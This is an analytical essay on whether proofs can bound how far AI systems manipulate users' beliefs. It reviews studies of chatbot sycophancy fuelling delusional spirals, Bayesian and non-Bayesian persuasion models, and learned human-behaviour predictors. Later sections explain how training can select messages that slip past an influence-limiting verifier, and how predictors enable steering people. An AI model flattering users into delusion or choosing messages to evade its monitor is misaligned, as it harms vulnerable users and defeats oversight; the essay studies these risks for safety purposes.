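Batista and Griffiths also prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user has just proposed, users' average belief stays where it started, however long they talk. Each user still grows steadily more certain of something, so her chance of ending up certain of a given falsehood equals the probability she initially gave it. For someone who starts at even odds, that is 50%, the same figure as in the simulation with a fully sycophantic bot.

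In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They drew up 28 content codes, had a language model apply them to the messages, and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. These results are what one would expect if the simulations were right, but they are weak evidence that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers recruited people who already believed that chatbots had harmed them, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group.

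Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, went further by modelling how delusional messages in 19 users' logs predicted later ones. A model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the logs far better than one in which only users influence chatbots, though Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one message can predict another without causing it. The strongest influence in their model was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds, on average, that its next message would endorse a delusion, whereas its messages raised the odds of a delusional reply from the user by a factor of about 1.5. The simulations leave out this strongest influence because the simulated bot has no memory of its own messages and responds only to the user's latest opinion.

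Most of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), its successor GPT-5 was much less sycophantic in a benchmark of simulated conversations. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), however, Luthra ran small tests on more recent models and got chatbots to push back against a simulated user's delusions, but they drifted back to affirming them within a few turns. The same models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

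### Repairing the standard

A defender of the Bayesian standard can respond by adding a requirement that either the system selects facts in a balanced way or users have a correct model of how it selects them.

Balanced selection would make the unaware user's assumption true, so she would need no special insight into the system. A developer can easily test part of this by asking the system the same question with different opinions attached and checking whether its choice of facts changes. But a system could pass that test and still favour its owner's products with every user. To rule this out, a verifier needs to know which facts are relevant and how common each sort is. Batista and Griffiths could sample fairly because they knew the rule, but nobody has that information for vaccines or investments.

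Simple substitutes don't work. If 60% of the facts support safety, a bot that strictly alternates between the two sides will leave a user who is unaware of the alternation at 50% forever. Contradicting the user as a general policy doesn't work either. When the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's experiment chose examples that conflicted with participants' guesses, 14.1% of participants found the rule, about half the rate with random examples.

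The requirement must also cover the choice of what to investigate. The prosecutor reports everything he finds, but he has already been selective in deciding where to look. An AI agent that searches the web or runs its own tests would need a balanced policy for those steps too. In the saver's case, the adviser would have to give her comparable evidence about both investments. She would then still prefer B, but the system would have to identify which options she was weighing.

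The alternative, a correct user model, leaves the system free to select what it tells users and requires them to allow for that selection. They would have to know how its replies depend on their own opinions, its earlier messages and its owner's interests, and weigh each reply accordingly. A general warning is not enough, since the aware user in the simulations already knows more than such a warning would tell her. Torres came to suspect that the chatbot was sycophantic and continued to spiral. Experiments would have to establish whether people usually discount what an interested source tells them, so a guarantee that depended on this would rest on psychology as well as Bayes' rule.

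A verifier could avoid relying on users' understanding by calculating the gap with the correct likelihoods instead of the user's own. The sycophant would then fail the check, because an unaware user gives its agreeable reports too much weight and its disagreeable ones too little. The judge and the saver would still have gaps of zero, so to protect them the specification would have to cover decisions as well as beliefs. It could require, for instance, that people choose at least as well as they would have with all the relevant evidence the system could have obtained. Checking that would take a model of what each person wants as well as how she updates.

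## The view that Bayes' rule can be adjusted to fit people

Defenders of an adjusted Bayesian model accept that nobody updates exactly by Bayes' rule, but they think the errors are regular enough to model. If a person's beliefs reliably move half as far as the evidence warrants, the modeller can add a factor of one half. The simplest proposals add two parameters to the formula. In more ambitious ones, modellers try to derive the errors from the limits of human thinking.

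### Two extra parameters

The most common adjustment in the economics literature, according to de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, is a rule that the economist David Grether published in 1980. It gives each term in the log-odds form of Bayes' rule its own weight:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

If c and d both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. The weight c sets how strongly a person responds to evidence. A value below 1 produces underinference, and a value above 1 produces overinference. The weight d sets how much the prior counts. A value below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a value above 1 means the person gives her initial opinion too much weight. The table applies the weighted rule to the reader who starts at 20% and sees a supplement review with a likelihood ratio of 3.

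| c | d | Error | Reader's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Underinference | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | Overinference | 69% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Base-rate neglect | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | Too much weight on the prior | 16% |

The reader in the last row ends up below 20% even though the review favours the supplement, because doubling the weight of her initial doubt more than cancels the evidence.

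One answer cannot determine both weights. A reader who jumps from 20% to 60% might have a d of 0.5 and a c of 1, or a d of 1 and a c of 1.63. To tell which, an experimenter could show her the same review when she starts at 50% on some other supplement. Her prior log odds are then zero, so d has no effect. She should reach 75% if c is 1, and 86% if c is 1.63.

The two weights affect a proof differently. If d is 1, a verifier that doesn't know a person's prior can still cap how far any message moves her. A limit of 1.58 bits of evidence becomes a limit of 1.58 × c bits of movement. If d is below 1, that cap no longer holds, because even a message with no evidential value moves her. With a d of 0.5, someone who gives a claim a 1% chance would rise to 9% after such a message. This prediction is odd and the rule may be wrong about empty messages, but a verifier that adopted the rule would have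 to allow for it.

The adjusted rule often describes experimental data well. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) fitted a model with a few parameters, including these two weights, to people's probability judgements and sorted them into two types. One type followed Bayes' rule apart from large random errors in calculation, while the other consistently updated too little. Because of these errors, the noisy Bayesians had a lower expected chance of winning in the task than the conservative type. The errors also matter for a guarantee, because a rule that correctly predicts a person's typical answer can still mispredict their next one.

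### Systematic distortions

Grether's rule belongs to a wider class that de Clippel and Zhang describe as systematically distorting beliefs. A person in this class acts as if she first computed the correct Bayesian posterior and then warped it. For a given prior, the warp is a fixed function: whatever message led to a Bayesian posterior of 43%, she ends at the same distorted figure. Under Grether's rule, the function is

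log odds she reaches = c × log Bayesian posterior odds + (d − c) × log prior odds

Another member of the class is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. *Conservative Updating* (2021) derives this rule from an axiom about how people's choices change when they learn something. The reader who moves from 20% to 30% fits it if she puts a weight of 9/16 on her prior, just as she fits Grether's rule with a c of 0.5. But the two rules give different results for strong evidence. If she saw conclusive proof that the supplement works, she would move to 55% under the averaging rule and to 100% under Grether's.

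The class also covers people who start from the wrong prior, and people who find it psychologically uncomfortable to move away from a belief they like. De Clippel and Zhang prove that a rule belongs to this class only if any two messages with the same likelihood ratio have the same effect on a person with a given prior. Under such a rule, the wording of the message can't matter, and neither can the other messages the sender might have sent.

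That condition excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet might carry the same evidence as a dull sentence, and no rule in the class could explain why the picture moves smokers further. The condition also excludes correlation neglect, in which a person treats reports that share an origin as independent. Someone who counts each copy of a review as new evidence behaves as if c were 3 after reading three copies and as if c were 5 after reading five, so no single warp describes both cases. This gap is serious because, as de Clippel and Zhang report, earlier work by Levy and colleagues found that a sender can get close to his ideal outcome with such a receiver if he sends enough related messages.

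### Calculating the sender's best policy

Within the class, a verifier can work out the most that a sender could achieve. Like the prosecutor, the sender can choose any distribution of Bayesian posteriors that averages to the receiver's prior. The receiver's distortion changes only how much the sender gains from each distribution, because the receiver acts on the distorted belief.

To find his best policy, the sender therefore plots his payoff at each Bayesian posterior, given the action she would take after warping it. He then draws the lowest curve that lies on or above this plot and never bends upwards, like a string stretched over the top. The curve's height at the prior is the best average payoff he can get. Economists call this method concavification, and Kamenica and Gentzkow used it for ideal Bayesians.

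For example, suppose the judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence has a c of 0.5 and a d of 1. She starts at odds of 3:7 and halves the evidence on the log scale, so the prosecutor needs a likelihood ratio of (7/3)², or about 5.4, to bring her to even odds. The same evidence would bring an ideal Bayesian to 70%, so the prosecutor's problem is the same as if he faced an ideal Bayesian who convicts only at 70% or above. His best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and about 13 of the 70 innocent ones.

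| Judge | Bayesian probability of guilt at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| c = 0.5, d = 1 | 70% | 43 | 13 |
| c = 2, d = 1 | 40% | 76 | 46 |
| c = 1, d = 0.5 | 40% | 76 | 46 |

De Clippel and Zhang prove that the sender never needs more distinct messages than there are possible states of the world, which keeps the calculation manageable in harder cases. However, he may need more messages than there are actions to recommend. With an ideal Bayesian, he loses nothing by replacing an elaborate message with a plain recommendation, but he can lose something when there are three or more states and c is not 1. In those cases, a verifier that checked only a system's recommendations could underestimate its influence.

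The method also works when the sender is unsure how the receiver updates. If the prosecutor knows only that the judge's estimate will be within 10 points of the Bayesian posterior, he can aim for a posterior of 60% instead of 50% and be certain of 50 convictions. A verifier would have to assume that the judge errs as far as possible in the prosecutor's favour, and allow for 75 convictions.

### No rule is safest in every situation

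In the table, the judge who underreacts is harder to exploit than the ideal Bayesian. If this always held, a developer could prove a guarantee for ideal Bayesians and extend it to everyone who updates less than they do. De Clippel and Zhang prove a similar result for a sender who wants a particular action regardless of the facts. He does better the closer a conservative receiver (one who averages her prior with the Bayesian posterior) comes to updating correctly.

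The result does not hold for all senders. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, an employee called Abe investigates a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. He gains 1 if his manager puts him in charge of a good venture and loses 2 if she puts him in charge of a bad one. But if she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good, she gives it to his colleague Bob. If she is an ideal Bayesian, Abe designs the investigation so that good news raises her belief to exactly 80%, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she instead puts a weight of one tenth on her prior, the good news can justify 83% confidence while raising her belief only to 80%. Because this news is more reliable, Abe runs fewer bad ventures, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

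De Clippel and Zhang prove that this is typical of rules in the class whose warps never send two Bayesian posteriors to the same belief. Given any two different rules of this kind, for each of them there is a situation in which the sender prefers a receiver who follows it to one who follows the other. Bayes' rule is one of these rules, so assuming that people follow it is neither the safest assumption in general nor the riskiest.

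This ranking is based on the sender's gain, which can differ from the receiver's loss. *The Perils of Overreaction* ranked rules by the receiver's largest possible loss and could distinguish underreaction from overreaction, so the two results don't conflict. Still, an error can help the person who makes it. Suppose a product's value to a shopper is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can get 0.6 by shopping elsewhere. If she is an ideal Bayesian, the seller recommends the product whenever it is worth more than 0.2 to her. Recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, just enough for her to buy, so she gains nothing from his advice.

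Now suppose she always knocks a quarter off her estimate. The seller can sell to her only if he limits his recommendations to products worth more than 0.6, which average 0.8 and seem to her to be worth 0.6. Her average outcome rises to 0.68, the best possible. If she knocked off more than 40%, no evidence would get her to buy, and her average outcome would fall back to 0.6. A developer who corrected her bias could make her worse off, unless the seller also changed his policy.

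*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies a more general version of Grether's rule and finds that distortion of the signal affects which kinds of facts the sender reveals fully, but distortion of the prior doesn't. Distortion of the prior still affects the numbers, as the last row of the table of judges shows.

### Making the best use of limited thought

Grether's rule describes errors without explaining them, so it gives little reason to expect the same c and d in a new situation. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) make a similar complaint about the study of biases in general. Psychologists have proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one people will use next.

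They instead assume that people make the best possible use of limited time and mental capacity. The modeller begins with the ideal solution to a problem, specifies which mental operations people can perform and how much time and effort each one takes, and works out the best strategy within those limits. If the strategy's predictions fail, the modeller revises the assumed limits and tries again. On this view, many biases result from a sensible compromise between accuracy and effort. A person who checks three reviews instead of 300 will sometimes be wrong, but reading the other 297 may not improve her choice enough to justify the time.

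Underinference has a neat explanation of this kind. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, assumes that changing one's mind takes effort and that a person minimises

distance from the correct posterior + λ × distance from the prior

where λ is the price of changing her mind and the distances are relative entropies, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution is Grether's rule with a d of 1 and a c of 1/(1 + λ). If changing her mind is free, c is 1 and she is an ideal Bayesian. If λ is 1, c is 0.5 and she moves from 20% to 30%, like the reader in the supplement example. This result doesn't depend on how the brain carries out the calculation.

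Since λ can't be negative, the derivation never gives a c above 1 and therefore can't account for overinference, the error that most worries anyone trying to limit influence. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people made this error in response to informative signals in all three versions of the experiment. A different set of costs might explain that result.

The broader idea that people's strategies depend on what a task demands has better support. In three experiments on perception, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, made it progressively harder for participants to succeed with a simple shortcut. A model with a simple mental representation fitted best while the shortcut worked, and one with a more complex representation fitted best once it stopped working. If the same is true of beliefs, a person may have one c when browsing idly and another when her savings are at stake.

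AI researchers are interested in resource rationality for a related reason. A system that learns people's goals from their behaviour has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the system can't do this reliably if it treats any mistake as possible, and proposes considering only the mistakes that a person making sensible use of limited resources would make.

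### Probabilities from a few mental samples

Sampling accounts are more specific about the limited resource, which they take to be the number of examples the brain can draw. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* (Chater, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the brain judges from examples drawn from memory or imagination and never calculates with probabilities. Its judgments would agree with probability theory if it could draw unlimited examples, but with only a few they err in ways that resemble many of the classic biases.

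Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, describe how a few examples might become a number. Imagine someone at a village fair who wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stand. She pictures one throw, and it succeeds. If she simply reported the proportion of successes, she would say 100%, which is absurdly confident after a single imagined throw. The Bayesian sampler hedges by adding a small number, β, to the count of successes and the same number to the count of failures:

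estimate = (successes + β) / (samples + 2β)

With a β of 1, her estimate is 2/3. If she pictures four throws that all succeed, it is 5/6. The added counts represent a prior about probabilities in general, before she has thought about coconuts. They make her estimates more accurate on average when she has few samples, and have less effect as she draws more.

It also draws her estimates towards 50%. Suppose she uses four samples and a β of 1. If she would call an event 90% likely with unlimited samples, her average estimate is 77%. If she would call it 2% likely, her average estimate is 18%.

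The same mechanism produces the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a compound event because each sample takes more work to check. If rain has an underlying probability of 10% and rain with wind 5%, four samples for rain and two for the combination give average estimates of 23% and 27.5%, so the less likely event seems more likely. People also overestimate small probabilities when they judge them separately, so their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole.

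Costello and Watts had already explained many of these patterns without assuming that people hedge. In their account, set out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people count examples from memory but occasionally misread one, taking a success for a failure or the reverse. These random errors alone push the average estimate towards 50%. If people misread one example in six, their average estimates for single events exactly match those of a Bayesian sampler with four samples and a β of 1.

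To separate the two accounts, Zhu and colleagues used conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. They asked 59 students to estimate the chances of various kinds of English weather and combined the answers in ways that should give zero if people follow probability theory. The noise model predicted that eight of these combinations would average zero, while the sampler predicted that they would not. Seven of the eight differed from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicted.

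The sampler also fit the average answers best for 40 of the 59 students, compared with 18 for the noise model and one for simple proportions. In a second experiment, with weather events that depended less on each other, the sampler fit best for 52 of 84. When Zhu and colleagues looked at individual answers instead, the sampler fit best in both experiments if they assumed that people draw no more than 17 samples. When they allowed larger numbers, the two models tied in the first experiment and the noise model fit better in the second. Average answers don't show how many samples people draw either, because doubling both β and the number of samples leaves them unchanged.

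These experiments concern how people estimate probabilities, not how messages change those estimates, but the hedge could distort measurements of updating. Suppose a reader correctly updates her underlying belief from 20% to 43% after a review. If she reports it with four samples and a β of 1, her answers will average 30% before the review and 45% after it. An experimenter who treated these answers as her beliefs would estimate her c at about 0.6. If she then acted on her underlying belief, a guarantee based on that estimate would understate how much the review had influenced her.

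Later versions of the theory drop the assumption that each sample is independent of the last. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues' *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) proposes a single sampling process to explain estimates, choices, confidence and response times. If each example that comes to mind leads to the next, the first strongly affects the estimate. Asking about "heart attack, cancer and other natural causes" can raise the estimate for natural causes as a whole, while mentioning rare causes can lower it. A sender could exploit this by choosing which examples to mention, without telling the receiver anything new.

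### The objection from flexibility

Critics object that Bayesian models are flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that modellers adjust the priors, likelihoods and goals they attribute to people until the behaviour looks optimal. They say that if the data had been different, modellers would have used a different model and still concluded that the behaviour was optimal. They add that researchers seldom test these models against simpler ones, which often predict similar behaviour.

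The supplement reader who jumps to 60% shows how easily this can happen. Her answer fits perfectly if she is overweighting the evidence, if she is neglecting her prior, or if she is an ideal Bayesian who thinks such a review is six times, rather than three times, as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. In resource-rational models, the modeller can also choose how much to penalise the time and effort of thinking. In sampling models, the modeller can also choose the procedure for drawing samples, on which *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) found no consensus.

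Zhu and colleagues acknowledge making this sort of choice in their own model. The sampler uses the same hedge for every question, which amounts to holding inconsistent priors about rain, wind and both together. A consistent prior would be about as easy to use, but the model would then give coherent answers on average, which people don't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that using one hedge for everything is simpler when it is unclear exactly what a question covers. That may be right, but it is the kind of explanation that Bowers and Davis distrust, because the model needs the inconsistent prior to fit the data.

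The best reply is that a flexible model can still be tested if the modeller stops adjusting it. An experimenter can estimate c and d from a person's reactions to reviews of supplements, then use the same values to predict her reactions to reports about investments. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that resource-rational models should do well at this, because once the costs are fixed, the modeller can calculate the best strategy for a new task. Lee and colleagues' experiments provide some support, since resource rationality predicted the direction in which people's representations would change when the task changed.

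That tests only direction, however, and a guarantee would need numbers. It would require knowing that a value of c measured on ordinary messages still holds for messages an AI system has chosen for their effect. Good fits to existing answers are weak evidence that it does. For instance, Zhu and colleagues fitted β and the number of samples separately to each student, using the same answers they then set out to explain.

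## The view that learned predictors should replace Bayesian models

Anyone who adjusts Bayes' rule has to guess what form people's errors take before measuring how large the errors are. Supporters of learned predictors would avoid this guess by training a model on records of many people's behavior, testing it on people outside those records, and using it as the human model in a guarantee.

The best argument for replacing Bayesian models with learned predictors is that a language model takes in the message itself, including its wording and tone. Bayes' rule needs someone to supply a likelihood ratio for each message. Grether's rule needs one too, and takes no account of how the message is worded. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites Frank and Goodman's argument that modern AI is usable as a scientific model of the mind because it can work from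 the same material people see.

The approach had an early success with gambles. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving risk. According to Oh and Gobet, the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also reproduced, from the data alone, prospect theory's S-shaped curve for how people value gains and losses.

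### Centaur

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

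For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back one participant in ten from training. Centaur assigned these participants' choices a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' models built for the individual tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data. When a familiar task about spaceships was changed to be about magic carpets, Centaur's figure was 60% and the specialised model's was 54%. On a gambling task with three options, where the closest training tasks had two, the figures were 66% and 38%. There was no specialised model to compare for logic questions, which they had deliberately left out of the training data, but the training raised Llama's figure from 15% to 19%.

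### Shortcuts and unfamiliar experiments

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage in these results came from patterns in the sequence of a participant's past choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions either deleted or replaced by an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two. It did best with the full text, so it was also using some information beyond the past choices.

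This kind of shortcut would be a serious fault in a predictor that a guarantee relies on. Suppose a saver has said five times that she trusts an investment. A predictor can score well by forecasting that she will say so again, whatever her adviser has just told her. But the guarantee depends on how the adviser's words affect her, which the shortcut leaves out.

Oh and Gobet tested how far the criticism goes by training 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and masking parts of the text in 27 experiments. Masking the content of what participants saw and of the feedback they received removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them performing worse than chance. Models trained this way evidently use much more than past choices.

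A second criticism is that predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur on its own choices in a task where one of two options is rewarded more often and the odds swap halfway through. People switch a few trials after the swap, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. A model that always predicts the previous choice would have the same fault, since it is right on nearly every trial but wrong the one time the person changes her mind. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour when they ran Centaur on its own in another task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the main human pattern there too.

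Bowers, who had complained of just-so stories in Bayesian modelling, also objects to Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues argue that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment, because it has none of the basic limits of human thinking. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A guarantee doesn't need a model that explains the mind, so part of this criticism doesn't apply here. The missing limits do matter, because a predictor that retains every word of a long conversation may mispredict a user who has forgotten the first half.

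Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* For their later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), they assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 208,000 participants. On Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people better than the original Llama did, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't address the question Namazova and colleagues raised about whole sessions.

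It is also hard to tell from such models' scores on old experiments how well they will predict new ones. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models performed almost equally well on the experiments they had trained on, giving new participants' choices typical probabilities of 58% to 60%. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the same models' typical probabilities ranged from 36% to 45%. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in the training data and "unvalidated beyond them". *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for developing theories about a task close to its training data, but recommends human participants for more distant tasks.

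### Tests on changes of belief

Most of the experiments in Psych-101 concern learning, memory and choices between options, so Centaur's scores provide little evidence about persuasion. Three other studies tested language models on belief change, but none used a model trained on a large body of human belief changes, as the view proposes. Their results therefore show how current models perform, not how well a model trained that way could perform.

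In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants gave their position on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, gave their position again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting position.

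The simulations did well on average, with only one of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, reliably biased in one direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and the typical error for an individual ranged from 0.64 of a step for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real people did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with the rankings of the people they were simulating. A high correlation wasn't to be expected, because people also disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, but a verifier most needs to predict which message will persuade a given user.

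The simulations also depended on being given people's starting positions. When the models had to infer these from the personal details, all six predicted final positions that were systematically wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each simulated round begins from the slightly wrong beliefs that the last one produced. A verifier would face the same problem in a long conversation. Even if it were given the user's initial beliefs, it would have to rely on its own predictions after the first message.

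In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how a particular person would respond to new circumstances. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and asked, for example, how their opinion of cameras would change if footage were kept for only two days. The models were given the interviews and predicted the 1,386 answers. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale, or within one point on a five-point scale.

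| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The same people, asked again after two weeks | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, given the same person's interview on another topic | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, given another person's interview | 39.3% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 58.2% |

The best model closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. That consistency estimate is uncertain because only 13 people contributed to the two-week comparison. The models were much better than the most-common-answer baseline at predicting which way people would move. But GPT-4o did worse when it was given the same person's views on a different topic, which suggests that it was matching opinions within a topic and had not learned how that person changes their mind.

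The two studies found opposite biases. The simulated people in Pohl and colleagues' study changed their minds too readily, while the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark too often predicted no change. The tasks also differed, with participants reading real arguments in one study and considering hypothetical policies in the other. A developer can't correct a predictor's bias with a fixed adjustment, because the bias may reverse in another setting.

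Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, and larger models generally made smaller errors within the model families that Pohl and colleagues examined. But greater capability may not be enough. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour, and that this loss of accuracy has grown in newer generations even as the raw models have improved. Telling the model a participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference.

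The third study, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), mostly tested whether language models can imitate a specified updating rule. It used criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, broken into separate pieces of evidence. A prosecutor revealed the evidence over three rounds, and a language model playing the court was told to update its belief in the defendant's guilt by Bayes' rule, Grether's rule or one of several others. Large models such as GPT-5 shifted their verdicts in the directions the rules predict. But the order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule, which gives the same result whatever the order.

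Small models did badly until Cheng and colleagues trained them on the correct answers. Training cut their average error by about a quarter on versions of the rules with more extreme parameters than those in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 24 percentage points to 17.5, which is still larger than most limits a guarantee would set. These scores measure how closely a model's answers match a Bayesian equation, not how well it predicts people.

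### Errors that a proof has to cover

Even with a much better predictor, a sound bound would have to allow for the largest error on any message the system could send. Average error only describes typical people reading typical messages. The best average error in Pohl and colleagues' study was 0.64 of a step on a scale only four steps long, and a margin wide enough for the worst cases would rule out very little. Some of that error is unavoidable, because people don't always answer the same way twice. When Li and colleagues repeated their questions, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.68 points on a five-point scale.

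*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on about a million individual decisions and built partly to produce virtual respondents that match treatment effects, meaning how much an experimental change alters people's answers. This aim is closer to what a guarantee against manipulation needs, because a limit on influence is a limit on an effect of this kind. But a predictor could match the average effect on a group exactly and still fail to predict that one person's answers would change three times as much.

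Developers could try to bound the rare large errors by testing. Suppose they try a predictor on 3,000 randomly chosen pairs of user and message, and it is never wrong by more than 10 percentage points. If such errors really occurred once in 1,000 cases or more, the chance of seeing none would be at most

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%

They can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This guarantee requires no theory of psychology, but it covers only users and messages drawn in the same way as the test cases. If an AI system can choose among a million wordings, a predictor with an error rate of 0.1% could badly misjudge a thousand of them, and the system may have a reason to pick one of those.

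### Messages chosen to beat the predictor

This can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive. Suppose a shopping assistant has a verifier that blocks any message predicted to shift the customer's belief by more than 10 points, and the developer trains the assistant on real sales. Training then favours messages that pass the check and still sell, which are disproportionately the ones whose effect the predictor underestimates.

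The table illustrates the scale with a simple calculation in which every candidate message has a predicted effect of exactly 10 points and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. It gives the average real effect of the most underestimated message, if training finds it.

| Messages to choose from | Real effect if errors have a standard deviation of 5 points | Real effect if it is 2.5 points |
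|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 22 |

Halving the errors halves the excess, but searching over more messages restores part of it. The calculation treats the errors as independent and assumes that training can find the best message. Real training would search less thoroughly, but extreme errors may be more common than a bell curve implies.

Training a predictor of beliefs on the messages that fool it requires testing messages on people, because that is the only way to discover that a message is more persuasive than predicted. The same repair works for image classifiers because an engineer can see that an altered picture still shows a cat. With beliefs, each round of repair exposes volunteers to the most manipulative messages the developers can find, and the retrained predictor has new mistakes to search for.

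A good predictor is also useful to a manipulator. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained systems against learned models of human choice and used them to steer people. A manipulator can practise on the model as often as it likes before it approaches a real person. Unlike the shopping assistant, which exploits the predictor's errors, this method relies on the predictor being accurate.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar with simulated targets. They trained small models as prosecutors, some against courts that always followed Bayes' rule and others against courts that followed a mixture of rules. The second group shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, even when the court was GPT-5 mini, which they had not trained against. Individual cases suggest that they had learned to stress causal links and anticipate counterarguments. Good advocates ordinarily do both, so the result shows greater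 influence but not necessarily manipulation.

One merit of a proof is that outsiders can inspect its assumptions. If the proof relies on a learned predictor, they need access to the predictor, but a manipulator with the same access could test messages on it before sending them. Li and colleagues forbid anyone to use their benchmark to persuade or target people, but this will not stop a determined manipulator. Publishing Bayes' rule carries less risk, because a sender can use it to work out how much evidence he needs but not which words will work.

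### Hybrids

A hybrid keeps Bayes' rule as its core and learns only the departures from it:

log odds reached = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + learned correction

A bound on how far people depart from Bayes' rule turns the assumption about people into a number that experiments can test. Suppose no message has a likelihood ratio above 3 and no one departs from Bayes' rule by more than one bit, a factor of two in the odds, on any message. A single message can then multiply the odds by at most 6, which takes a reader from 20% to 60%. Over ten messages, the limit is a factor of about 60 million, compared with 59,049 for an ideal Bayesian. The bound is also easy to misuse. A developer can cap the network's correction at one bit with a line of code, but the theorem applies only if people's actual departures stay within one bit, including on messages that nobody has tested.

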